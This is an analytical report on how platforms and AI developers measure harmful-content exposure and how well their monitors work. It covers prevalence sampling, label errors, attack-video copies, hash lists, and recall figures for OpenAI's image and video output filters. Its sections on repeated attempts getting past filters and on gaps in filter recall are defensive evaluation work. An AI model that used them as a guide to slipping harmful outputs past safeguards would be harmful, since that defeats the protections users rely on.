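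Let C be the number of views an item got in a given period, and let Y be 1 if the item breaks the rules and 0 if it does not. Summing over all items, harmful or not:

Prevalence = Σ(C × Y) / ΣC

Prevalence multiplied by total views gives the exposure that the platform failed to prevent. If harm is proportional to views, an evaluator who also has an estimate of the views that removals prevented can calculate the share of harm prevented. Suppose 0.1% of a platform's 10 billion views went to violating content, and removals prevented another 5 million such views. People saw violating content 10 million times instead of 15 million, so the platform prevented a third of the harm.

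### Why the sample consists of views

A random sample of posts would mostly contain posts that hardly anyone saw. Facebook points out that in a sample of views, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to turn up than a post seen once. It compares sampling views to air-quality testing, which measures the concentration of pollutants in the air people breathe.

Facebook gives four reasons why people see violating content, and a sample of views covers them all:

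- The platform detects the content, or a user reports it, only after people have seen it.
- People see it while it waits for review.
- The platform reviews it and wrongly leaves it up.
- Nobody detects or reports it.

The first two are delays and the last two are misses. Facebook says misses of the last kind sometimes cause more exposure than delays do. If reviewers record the reason for each violating view in the sample, an operator can see whether faster review or better detection would prevent more harm.

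"Prevalence" can also refer to a share of items. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the share of rule-breaking posts among those that Facebook's automated systems left up.

### Checking riskier content more often

Violations are so rare that a simple random sample contains few of them. If prevalence is 0.2%, a sample of 4,000 views contains about eight violations, and the prevalence estimate has a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points.

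*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube gets a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. YouTube divides views into four groups by the risk score a classifier gave the video, plus a fifth group for videos without a score. It samples the riskier groups more heavily, then weights each group's result by its share of all views. In Barnett's illustration, the riskiest group has 1% of views but 6.4% of the sample. The standard deviation falls to 0.054 points, the same improvement as reviewing about 70% more views at random. Averaging over a quarter reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 points.

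Barnett, a statistician at MIT, concluded that the method was sound. Google commissioned and paid for the assessment, which did not cover YouTube's underlying data or the quality of its reviewers' decisions.

### Pinterest's estimator

Pinterest goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which the company runs daily:

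1. Give each item a weight w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε), where C is its views that day and s is a risk score from the classifiers Pinterest uses for enforcement. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. An item without a score can get the day's median score, which keeps new content in the draw.
2. Draw items at random, each with probability p = w / Σw.
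3. Have a language model label each drawn item as violating or not.
4. Divide each item's views by its draw probability, so that items with a high chance of selection count for less.

Summing over the draws, the estimate is:

Estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

The risk score affects which items the model checks, but not how it labels them. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise without making it systematically too high or too low.

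Suppose that ν and γ are both 1 and ε is negligible. Low-risk posts have a score of 0.01 and get 99% of views. High-risk posts have a score of 0.99 and get 1% of views. The two groups then have equal total weight, so each gets about half of 20,000 draws. The model finds 1 violation among 10,000 low-risk draws and 1,000 among 10,000 high-risk draws. With these weights, C / p is proportional to 1 / s, so a low-risk draw counts 99 times as much as a high-risk one:

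Estimated prevalence = (1 × 99 + 1,000 × 1) / (10,000 × 99 + 10,000 × 1) = 0.11%

Violations make up 5% of the draws, so an evaluator who forgot to reweight them would overestimate prevalence by a factor of 45.

The formula that Dobi and colleagues use for the 95% confidence interval gives a margin of about 0.02 percentage points. Sampling by views alone would give a margin of about 0.05 points and would need five times as many labels to match the smaller margin.

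The single low-risk violation contributes 9% of the estimate but about 90% of its variance. If 1 in 10,000 low-risk draws is a violation on average, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. The estimate would then be about 0.10%, with a margin of less than 0.01 percentage points, and the interval would probably exclude the true value. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious of a very narrow interval, especially when a new kind of harm might be getting low risk scores.

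In Pinterest's production data, using risk scores made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5 to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports are a poor substitute for sampling. They keep Pinterest's actual prevalence confidential.

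### Errors in the labels

Pinterest's policy experts label a reference set of items, and a language model must agree with them well enough before the company uses its labels. People then recheck a random part of each day's sample. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, and its labels cost about 95% less than theirs.

Accuracy is as poor a guide here as it is for monitors. Suppose true prevalence is 0.11%, and the model catches 95% of violations but also mislabels 1 in 1,000 harmless views. Measured prevalence would be 0.20%, and half of the apparent violations would be mistakes. A standard correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen formula, uses the labeler's recall r and false positive rate f:

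True prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With the right values, this gives 0.11% again. But an evaluator who thought f was 0.05% instead of 0.1% would get 0.16%. Estimating f to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 expert-labeled harmless items.

Pinterest prefers to monitor r and f without routinely applying the correction. This is reasonable for tracking a trend if the errors stay constant, but it leaves the level of prevalence uncertain. Errors in human labels create the same uncertainty. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* acknowledges that the confidence intervals for YouTube's rate do not account for reviewers' mistakes.

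### Recent figures

Meta reported two main changes in prevalence for the first half of 2026, one of which affected both Facebook and Instagram.

| Content | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
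| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rate of about 0.01% for all violations on Snapchat in the second half of 2025 and 0.0003% for what the company considers severe harms. The severe category is apparently narrow, because the same report gives a rate of 0.00105% for child sexual exploitation and abuse alone.

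The NZ Herald reported that YouTube's rate was between 0.63% and 0.72% in late 2017. By the first quarter of 2021 it was 0.18%, according to Barnett. These figures are too old to compare with Meta's and Snap's. TikTok's headline figures are percentages of removed videos, so they cannot be compared with any of these rates.

Even rates from the same year are hard to compare across platforms. Snap's figure covers all its rules, each of Meta's covers one policy, and YouTube's excludes spam and livestreams.

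A platform could lower its prevalence by removing anything doubtful, so an evaluator also needs to know how often removals are wrong. Meta began publishing a global precision figure in late 2025, which reviewers estimate by relabeling a sample of the content Meta has acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, or roughly one mistake for every ten correct decisions.

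Errors look much rarer as a share of everything people post. In March 2026, Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Precision also counts each item once, so it does not show how many people would have seen the lawful or harmless posts that Meta removed.

### The case for prevalence

Facebook argues that a measure of enforcement should capture every reason people see harmful content. Prevalence does this, whereas measures of speed reflect only delays. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues, as Schultz did at Facebook, that how many people see content matters more than how long it stays online.

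Prevalence also has an advantage over the share of engagement prevented, which a platform can improve by leaving old harmful posts online. Prevalence stays the same whether the platform keeps or removes a post that nobody views any more. It falls when the platform demotes a harmful post, because fewer people see it, although a count of removals would not include the demotion.

### The dispute over Facebook's proactive rate

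Many platforms emphasize the proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before a user reported it. In 2021, Facebook's published rate for hate speech was above 90%. That October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which employees estimated that Facebook removed only 3 to 5% of hate speech.

Both figures could be right. Suppose people publish 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 4,000 of them, including 3,880 that its software found before users reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, but recall is 4%. If users then report another 4,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes those too, recall doubles to 8% and the proactive rate falls to 48.5%. A platform can therefore have a worse proactive rate because it removed more harmful content.

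People easily mistake the proactive rate, which is the share of *removed* videos that software flagged first, for recall. YouTube wrote in 2021 that automated flagging could detect 94% of all violating content on the site, but that figure is presumably the proactive rate from Google's enforcement data. The NZ Herald then made a third claim, reporting that computers detected 94% of problematic videos before anyone viewed them.

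Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, answered the *Journal* within hours. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), he argued that prevalence was the most important measure and that it had fallen to about 0.05% of views. Engadget reported that he called it wrong to focus on removals alone, because Facebook had to be confident before removing a post and had other ways to limit hate speech. According to Gizmodo, he also denied that the company had deliberately misrepresented its progress.

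Rosen was right that removals are only one way to reduce exposure, but his reply did not refute the leaked estimate. Prevalence can be 0.05% because Facebook removes most hate speech, because its ranking system shows hate speech to few people, or because few people post it. A month later, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) credited the decline to both better technology and changes in News Feed. The decline therefore shows little about how much hate speech Facebook's classifiers caught.

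Critics' evidence was also weak. Media Matters, an advocacy group, responded with examples of posts that seemed to break Facebook's rules. These examples prove that Facebook missed some hate speech, but not how much.

### What a low rate can hide

Two platforms with a prevalence of 0.1% may have very different monitors. If prevalence without the monitor would have been 0.11% on one platform and 1% on the other, the first monitor prevented 9% of the exposure and the second prevented 90%. Prevalence measures only the exposure that remained, and it can change when people post different content, even if the monitor works as before. The prevalence of violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which supports Meta's explanation that events outside the platforms caused the rise.

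Changes to the rules or the labels can also raise or lower the figure. Google's change log, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, attributes a slight increase in YouTube's rate to stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta said it "appeared to increase" because of changes to reviewers' training and workflows, which affect how they label samples.

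That apparent rise was slightly larger than the fall in nudity on Facebook that Meta credits to language models. Meta also announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The Facebook figure comes from the first of those reports, so the new measurement may explain some of the fall. If the same model enforces the rules and labels the sample, the audit will also tend to miss whatever the monitor missed. Pinterest avoids some of this problem by using enforcement scores only to choose the sample.

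Prevalence covers only content that breaks the platform's own rules. The *Chicago Tribune* headline did more damage to vaccination intentions than all the flagged links together, but it would not have counted if Facebook's rules allowed it. On Snapchat, users filed 795,267 reports of false information in the second half of 2025, and Snap acted on 5,202 of them. Its prevalence rate for false information was 0.00000% of views. Many of the reports may have been mistaken, but the rate does not measure how often people saw false content that Snap permits.

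User surveys rely on users' definitions of harm rather than the platform's. According to Social Media Today, a complaint on behalf of 33 US states contrasted Meta's figure of 10 or 11 hate speech views in 10,000 with an internal survey in which 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination. In a December 2025 filing quoted in MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025), state attorneys general accused Meta of promoting its prevalence metric "while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view."

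These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the survey measures how many people encounter hate speech, while prevalence measures the share of views that contain it. If 1 in 1,000 views is hate speech and exposure is random, someone who looks at 200 posts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one hateful post. Meta's figure could be correct and still mislead readers about how many people see hate speech.

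Some harms may hardly appear in a sample of viewed posts. The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* describes another internal survey, in which 13% of Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. A sample of public post views would miss an advance made in a private message, and such an advance may not break a content rule.

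An average also doesn't show how exposure is distributed. Suppose a million people each view 1,000 posts in a week, and 0.1% of those views are harmful. If the harmful views are spread at random, 63% of users see at least one. If they are divided equally among 1% of users, each of those 10,000 people sees 100 harmful posts and everyone else sees none. The second pattern could be much worse for posts that encourage self-harm, for example. Dobi and colleagues suggest measuring user reach, the share of daily users who see at least one violation, alongside prevalence. Reach distinguishes the two patterns, but it would make the second look better, so an evaluator also needs the number of harmful views per exposed user.

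The violative view rate also doesn't show how views are spread across videos. It is the same whether one violating video gets a million views or a million violating videos get one each. Yet Google told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it uses this rate to measure "virality" on YouTube.

A small percentage can also represent a large number of views. In 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, calculated from Facebook's prevalence figure that users might see hate speech as many as 10 billion times a week. Facebook told Fortune (2020) that people should not use the metric to make assumptions about the average user's experience. When YouTube introduced its rate, it declined to disclose total views of violating videos, arguing that a percentage gave better context.

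The overall rate of violating views counts every such view equally, so a platform could lower it by removing more spam while threats increased. Snap avoids this problem by publishing a rate for each policy, but the most severe harms are often the rarest, and their rates are the hardest to estimate.

Torabi and colleagues describe Facebook policies that only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 posts violate. With about 1,000 labels per policy per day, many daily samples contain no violations. They therefore combine up to 30 days of labels with classifier scores and report an upper bound that the true rate has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. If 30,000 randomly chosen items contained no violations, the upper bound would be about 0.012%, which is twelve times a true rate of 1 in 100,000. If a new monitor halved that true rate, a sample of the same size would usually still contain no violations, and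 the bound would not change.

Snap gives rates as low as 0.00003%, or 3 views in 10 million, without margins of error. With simple random sampling, the company would have to check about 33 million views to find ten such violations.

### Crediting a fall to a monitor

Platforms rarely publish the comparisons that would show whether a safety measure works. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reviewed the 2025 risk assessments that Snap and YouTube had to prepare under EU law, and found no data showing that their safety measures reduced risk. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) makes the same criticism of TikTok. In its assessment, TikTok reported removing 20,766 videos about suicide and self-harm after user reports over three quarters. That number could rise because TikTok got better at removing such videos or because users posted more of them.

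A before-and-after comparison of prevalence has to rule out other explanations for the change. The evaluator should first hold the rules and labels constant, for example by having the new reviewers or model relabel a sample from the earlier period. Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel old samples for this reason. The evaluator should then look for a comparison group, such as another country or a similar platform, where the monitor did not change but outside events would have had the same effect.

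For instance, Meta reported a fall in nudity on Facebook but no notable change on Instagram. If it deployed the new language models only on Facebook, the difference between the platforms is evidence that the models worked. If it deployed them on both, either the models worked much better on Facebook or something else caused the fall there.

Randomization gives stronger evidence because chance decides where the monitor acts. If the groups with and without the monitor have similar total views, and harm is proportional to views:

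Harm-prevented share = 1 − (prevalence with the monitor / prevalence without it)

If prevalence is 0.08% with the monitor and 0.12% without it, the monitor prevented a third of the harm.

A platform could hide flagged posts from a random half of its users, but those users would stop resharing the posts to the other half. Prevalence would fall in both groups, so comparing them would understate the effect of hiding the posts. Randomizing whole communities or countries reduces this spillover but leaves fewer groups to compare. For severe harms, platforms should not deliberately leave known violations online, but they could still randomize which extra detection tool or review order they use.

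Experiments also need many labels. In Barnett's illustration, YouTube checks 4,000 views a day and the true rate is 0.20%. YouTube would have an 80% chance of detecting a week-to-week change only if the change were about 40% or more. Comparing whole quarters lowers the detectable change to about 11%, but gives outside events more time to affect the result.

Pinterest's researchers propose a cheaper method for experiments. They use a labeled sample to estimate how likely an item with a given risk score is to be a violation, and apply those probabilities to all the views in the experiment. This reduces random error, but it can understate a monitor's effect. If the monitor removes most of the real violations among high-scoring posts, the high-scoring posts that remain are less likely to be violations than estimated. An evaluator can check for this by labeling a separate sample from each experimental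 group.

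## Counting copies, repeated attempts and substitutes

The harm-prevented formula treats every item as separate. But a monitor can stop an item and prevent only part of its harm, or none of it, when people upload the same video a million times or when viewers who lose one source of harmful material find another.

### Two attack videos

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. The stream had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 by the time Facebook removed it, according to Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended. Before Facebook learned of the video, someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

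In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch attack, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these, or about 80%, at upload and took down the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) mistakenly adds the two figures together, but Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) states that the 1.5 million includes the 1.2 million.

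The 80% leaves out copies that Facebook never found, so it is not recall. In Squire's *Digital Threat Report*, a search of more than 20 platforms found dozens of copies of this video and two later attack videos still online years afterwards. Rosen also gave no view count for the 300,000 copies that got onto Facebook. If each had only ten views, people watched them three million times in total, 750 times as often as the original.

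In the second case, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on May 14, 2022, and streamed the attack on Twitch. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots. Ofcom puts the live audience at 28 people or fewer, one of whom probably saved a copy. A copy on Streamable, a small video host, got more than 3 million views before the site removed it the next day, according to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022). One Facebook post linking to that copy got 46,000 shares and stayed up for more than 10 hours.

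| Measure | Christchurch (Facebook) | Buffalo (Twitch) |
|---|---|---|
| Items caught | 80% of the copies Facebook found were blocked at upload | The only stream |
| Delay for the original | First user report 29 minutes after the start | Under 2 minutes from the first shots |
| Views of the original before removal | About 4,000 | About 28 or fewer |
| Views of copies | Not published | Over 3 million for one copy |

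Twitch's recall was perfect and its delay was about as short as anyone could expect, but a single copy elsewhere drew more than 100,000 times the stream's audience. The quick removal may still have prevented some harm by limiting how much violence viewers could record and how many could record it. But an evaluator who looked only at Twitch would conclude that the removal had prevented nearly all the harm.

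Ofcom compares the Buffalo shooting with one in Memphis four months later, which the gunman partly streamed on Facebook. Technology companies activated the same emergency protocol both times, but the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom infers that the industry's response had very little to do with how far the footage spread. The comparison can't establish that, because it doesn't include an attack without the protocol. It does suggest that demand for the two videos differed, possibly because the Buffalo gunman had an ideological following. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use one attack as the baseline for another.

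### Matching files against shared lists

Platforms find copies by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, for each upload and comparing it with a list of hashes of known harmful files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all. A perceptual hash changes only a little when someone resizes or compresses an image, so software can match two hashes that are close enough.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested how well openly available methods recognize altered copies. They set each method to allow one false match per 10 million comparisons. The best methods recognized up to 75.5% of altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognized 65%.

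That false-match rate is less strict than it sounds, because software compares each upload with the whole list. With 408,000 items on the list, about 4% of harmless uploads would match at least one if false matches were independent. A large platform would need either people to check the matches or a stricter standard, which would miss more altered copies.

Most uploads are easier to match than the altered images in this test. Squire found that most of the videos posted in the days after the attacks were direct copies. Suppose 90% of copies are unaltered and the software matches all of them, along with 75.5% of the rest. Its recall is then almost 98%, but all further views go to the copies it missed. After Christchurch, Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some people had altered it to avoid detection, others unintentionally. Facebook also began matching the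 soundtrack to find versions whose pictures had changed too much to match.

The 408,000 items make up a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an organization of technology companies. When one member adds the hash of a terrorist video, the others can look for the video on their own platforms. GIFCT (2025) says that a match does not automatically remove anything, since each company applies its own rules. The database therefore has no recall of its own, and an evaluator has to measure what each platform does with the matches.

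The Buffalo case shows three limits of such a list:

- Someone has to add a hash before the software can match anything, so the list cannot stop a live stream of a new attack. GIFCT activated its protocol about two hours after the shooting.
- A list of files doesn't cover links. Facebook told Ofcom that most of what spread on its platforms was links to copies hosted elsewhere.
- The list only helps companies that use it. Streamable was not a member at the time. It joined in 2024 but was not among the companies GIFCT listed that year as connected, or connecting, to the database.

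Membership has grown since then, with seven companies joining in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). A shared list can also spread mistakes, since one wrongly added hash may lead several platforms to remove the same lawful video. By the end of 2024, members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes.

Counting every copy can also inflate a monitor's score. The database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, and roughly 92,000 of them related to the Christchurch attack. Suppose a platform catches 1.2 million of 1.5 million uploads of one video, and half of 100,000 unrelated harmful items. Its recall is 78% if every upload counts separately, but about 50% if all copies of the video count as one case.

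### Repeated attempts

Where a single success can do most of the harm, blocking nearly every attempt may not be enough. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

1 − r^k

| Catch rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
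| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the monitor would need a catch rate of about 99.95%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a monitor usually gives the same verdict on the same file and tends to give similar verdicts on similar files. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that altered copies of one source "succeed or fail together" far more often than independent items would. This lowers the chance that anything gets through. Suppose a monitor catches every attempt in 98% of cases but only half of the attempts in the other 2%. Its average catch rate is still 99%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 2%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent.

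The average is one success per 100 attempts whether the attempts are independent or correlated. When they are correlated, the successes are concentrated in a few cases, each with about 50. The formula that assumes independence therefore overstates how often the monitor fails and understates how many attempts succeed when it does.

The chance that at least one attempt gets through rises when people learn from failed attempts. If the catch rate is 99% for the first 50 attempts and 95% for the next 50, that chance is 95%. Operators can lower it by suspending accounts or adding newly found copies to the list. If a platform reliably stopped each person after five attempts, the chance would be 5%, although people may return with new accounts.

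An evaluator can't tell from recall alone which effect is stronger. It is better to test the monitor on realistic series of attempts and record the share of series in which at least one attempt gets through, and the average number of successes. That share matters more for intimate images, while the total number of views matters more for hoaxes.

### Vaccine posts after Facebook's removals

After a platform removes every copy of a post, its audience may still look for something similar. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020. They had identified 206 antivaccine pages and groups just before the removals began, and 110 provaccine ones for comparison. Only administrators can post on a Facebook page, while any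 member can post in a group.

The researchers fitted a trend to a year of weekly data, extended it to February 2022, and compared the projection with what happened. Facebook removed 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 28 of the 92 antivaccine groups. The table gives posts and engagement as a percentage of the level projected from the earlier trend, with 95% confidence intervals for the antivaccine figures.

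| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Antivaccine pages | 49% (45–53%) | 73% (28–190%) |
| Antivaccine groups | 32% (27–38%) | 133% (105–169%) |
| Provaccine pages | 72% | 78% |
| Provaccine groups | 115% | 109% |

Engagement with antivaccine pages did not fall significantly under Facebook's policy, and engagement with antivaccine groups was a third higher than predicted. A count of removals or remaining posts would have missed this and made the policy look very effective. Broniatowski and colleagues argue that Facebook's design made substitutes easy to find, because pages linked to one another and several groups posted the same links. Their simulation fitted the data best when removals shifted demand to the remaining pages and groups rather than reducing it.

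News could also explain the rise in engagement. COVID-19 vaccines became available just as the policy began, so interest in the subject would probably have risen anyway. In that case, the earlier trend is too low a baseline, and the removals may have prevented a lot of engagement. The comparison with provaccine groups is meant to account for this. Engagement with antivaccine groups rose 22% relative to provaccine groups, which was no longer statistically significant. But there were only eight provaccine groups, and news about side effects might well have interested the two audiences differently.

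In September 2020, Facebook had also stopped using angry reactions as a reason to promote posts in its feed. This could have changed engagement independently of the removals, and the year of data before the policy includes only about two months of the new ranking.

Some of the audience may also have moved to private groups or other platforms, where the study would miss any replacement. Five antivaccine groups became private, and the study covers only public ones. Links to the video and social networking sites BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in antivaccine pages and groups, although YouTube and Twitter were tightening their rules in the same period, which may have contributed to the increase.

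The estimates are also uncertain. For antivaccine pages, the interval runs from a 72% fall in engagement to a 90% rise, so the study doesn't show that the removals had no effect on those pages. The estimated rise for groups was 52% in the preprint, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, and 33% in the published version.

### Estimating a replacement rate

The replacement rate is the share of directly prevented harm that substitutes bring back. The vaccine study gives a rough estimate if we assume the missing posts would have had average engagement. Posts on antivaccine pages fell 51% below the trend, so without substitutes engagement should also have fallen by 51%. It fell by 27%, which implies that substitutes replaced about 47% of the lost engagement.

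Given the interval for engagement, that 47% becomes a range from below zero to 276%. The same calculation for groups gives 149%, with a range of 107 to 201%. A rate above 100% means engagement ended up higher than it would have if Facebook had removed nothing. Removals could cause this by attracting attention to a subject, but vaccine news is at least as likely a reason here.

Other studies also leave the rate of substitution uncertain. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three other websites after MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in May 2025. They used activity in other pornographic genres to predict how much deepfake activity each website would have had if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Actual activity was at or above the prediction on all three.

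The study is good evidence that activity on other sites did not collapse after MrDeepfakes shut down, but it doesn't give a replacement rate because it doesn't subtract the activity lost on MrDeepfakes. The shutdown also came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, so the study can't separate the effects of the two events. On one website, activity had begun to rise before either event.

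Substitutes can replace only part of what was removed. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) describes research on users who left Reddit for other platforms after it banned their communities. Most became drastically less active, but some became much more toxic. An evaluator should therefore estimate how much harm substitutes do, because counting them alone could miss a change in severity.

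Researchers can rarely follow the same people from one platform to another. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) looks for discussion of migration on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. It acknowledges that this cannot establish whether individuals moved, and that Voat was only one possible destination. A single replacement rate would hide this uncertainty, so an evaluator should use a range:

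1. Group all copies and altered versions of an item into one case, including copies on other platforms where possible. Set the rule for what counts as the same case before looking at the results.
2. Estimate the harm the whole case would have done without the monitor, and subtract the harm that all its copies actually did. Do not multiply the number of blocked copies by the average views per copy, because many of those copies would have competed for the same viewers.
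3. Choose a low and a high replacement rate from studies of similar content, and state the reasons for each. Leave out copies already counted in the case, or their harm will count twice.
4. Multiply the harm prevented directly by (1 − replacement rate) for both ends of the range.

Suppose a video would have had a million views without the monitor, and all its copies together had 400,000 with it. The monitor directly prevented 60% of the exposure. If the replacement rate is between 20% and 80%, and the substitutes are as harmful per view as the video, the net reduction is between 12% and 48%. If the replacement rate could be as high as 100%, the monitor may have prevented nothing overall.

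Uncertainty about the replacement rate matters less when comparing two monitors. If the same rate applies to both and is below 100%, the monitor that prevents more harm before accounting for replacement also prevents more after. But the rate could differ if one monitor removes individual posts and the other closes whole communities.

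## Applying the measures to AI output filters and deployment monitors

AI developers know much less than social networks about what happens to harmful content after release. A social network can count a post's views and delete it later, but a picture saved from a chatbot can be shared on sites the developer doesn't control. Developers therefore mostly report how often harmful outputs get past their monitors, not how much harm those outputs cause.

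### What developers publish

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce images that break its rules. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then checked how many of the violating images would have been caught by its two layers of filtering, one that reads the request and one that inspects images. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and uses tools before generating an image, so few images broke the rules that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get a larger sample.

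| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either check (recall) | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outputs, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters miss 12.5% of violating images in thinking mode and 3.9% in instant mode, yet users would see a violating image about equally often. In thinking mode the model turns more harmful requests into harmless pictures, so the filters have less to catch. Comparing the two modes by recall would therefore wrongly suggest that thinking mode is less safe. The filters stop 21 violating images per 100 prompts in instant mode, compared with 6 in thinking mode. The figure an evaluator needs depends on whether the baseline is the model without filters or no safeguards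 at all.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 no longer reports recall and instead sorts each prompt's outcome into one of three groups. The table shows some of the results for one of the two models the card covers.

| Type of prompt | Harmless image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
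| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The categories differ more than the last column suggests. If every blocked prompt would have led to a violating image, the filters caught 99% of those images in the sexual category but only 78% in the wrongdoing category. Preventing sexual images also depends far more on the filters, because the model rarely responds to a sexual request with a harmless image. If the filters failed, nine in ten of these prompts could produce a violating image.

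Some of the samples are small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a test of 39 prompts, in which the system blocked six prompts and answered the rest harmlessly. Even with no failures in 39 tries, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. OpenAI acknowledges that sample sizes limit precision and that neither new model differs significantly from Images 2.0 in how often it shows a violating image.

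Images 2.0 showed violating images for 1.64% of prompts in the September test and 0.8 to 0.9% in April. These rates depend heavily on the prompts and the grading, so they are useful for comparing models within one card but not across cards.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) evaluates a video generator's filters separately from the model. OpenAI made the test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the usual training to refuse, and then ran the filters on them. Recall ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm.

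The Sora card also reports false alarms, which the two image cards do not. The filters let through 94.6% of harmless content in the self-harm category and blocked the other 5.4%. If 1 video in 1,000 broke the self-harm rules and these rates held in ordinary use, fewer than 2% of the videos blocked under those rules would be harmful. The real figure is probably higher, because harmless test items tend to resemble violations more than ordinary requests do.

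### From test prompts to real requests

OpenAI warns in both image cards that its test prompts do not reflect how often such requests occur in production traffic. This matters because a test gives each prompt the same weight, while users may make one kind of harmful request a million times and another kind never. If f is how often users make a kind of request, and d is the share of the resulting harmful outputs that the filter catches:

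Traffic-weighted recall = Σ(f × d) / Σf

A few kinds of request may produce most of an image generator's harmful images, much as a few posts get most of the views on a social network. This can happen even if nobody shares any single image widely. Suppose a test has one prompt for each of 100 kinds of harmful request, and the filter catches 98 of them. If the two kinds it misses make up 60% of harmful requests in real use, the filter stops only 40% of harmful outputs.

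A developer can estimate what its filters miss in real use by drawing a random sample of released outputs and having people or a slower, stronger model label them. This is like a prevalence audit, except that each output counts once, however many people see it. The developer can then multiply the harmful share by the number of outputs released to estimate how many harmful ones got through. None of the three OpenAI cards gives such a number, so a reader cannot tell whether a 1% failure rate means ten harmful images a day or ten thousand.

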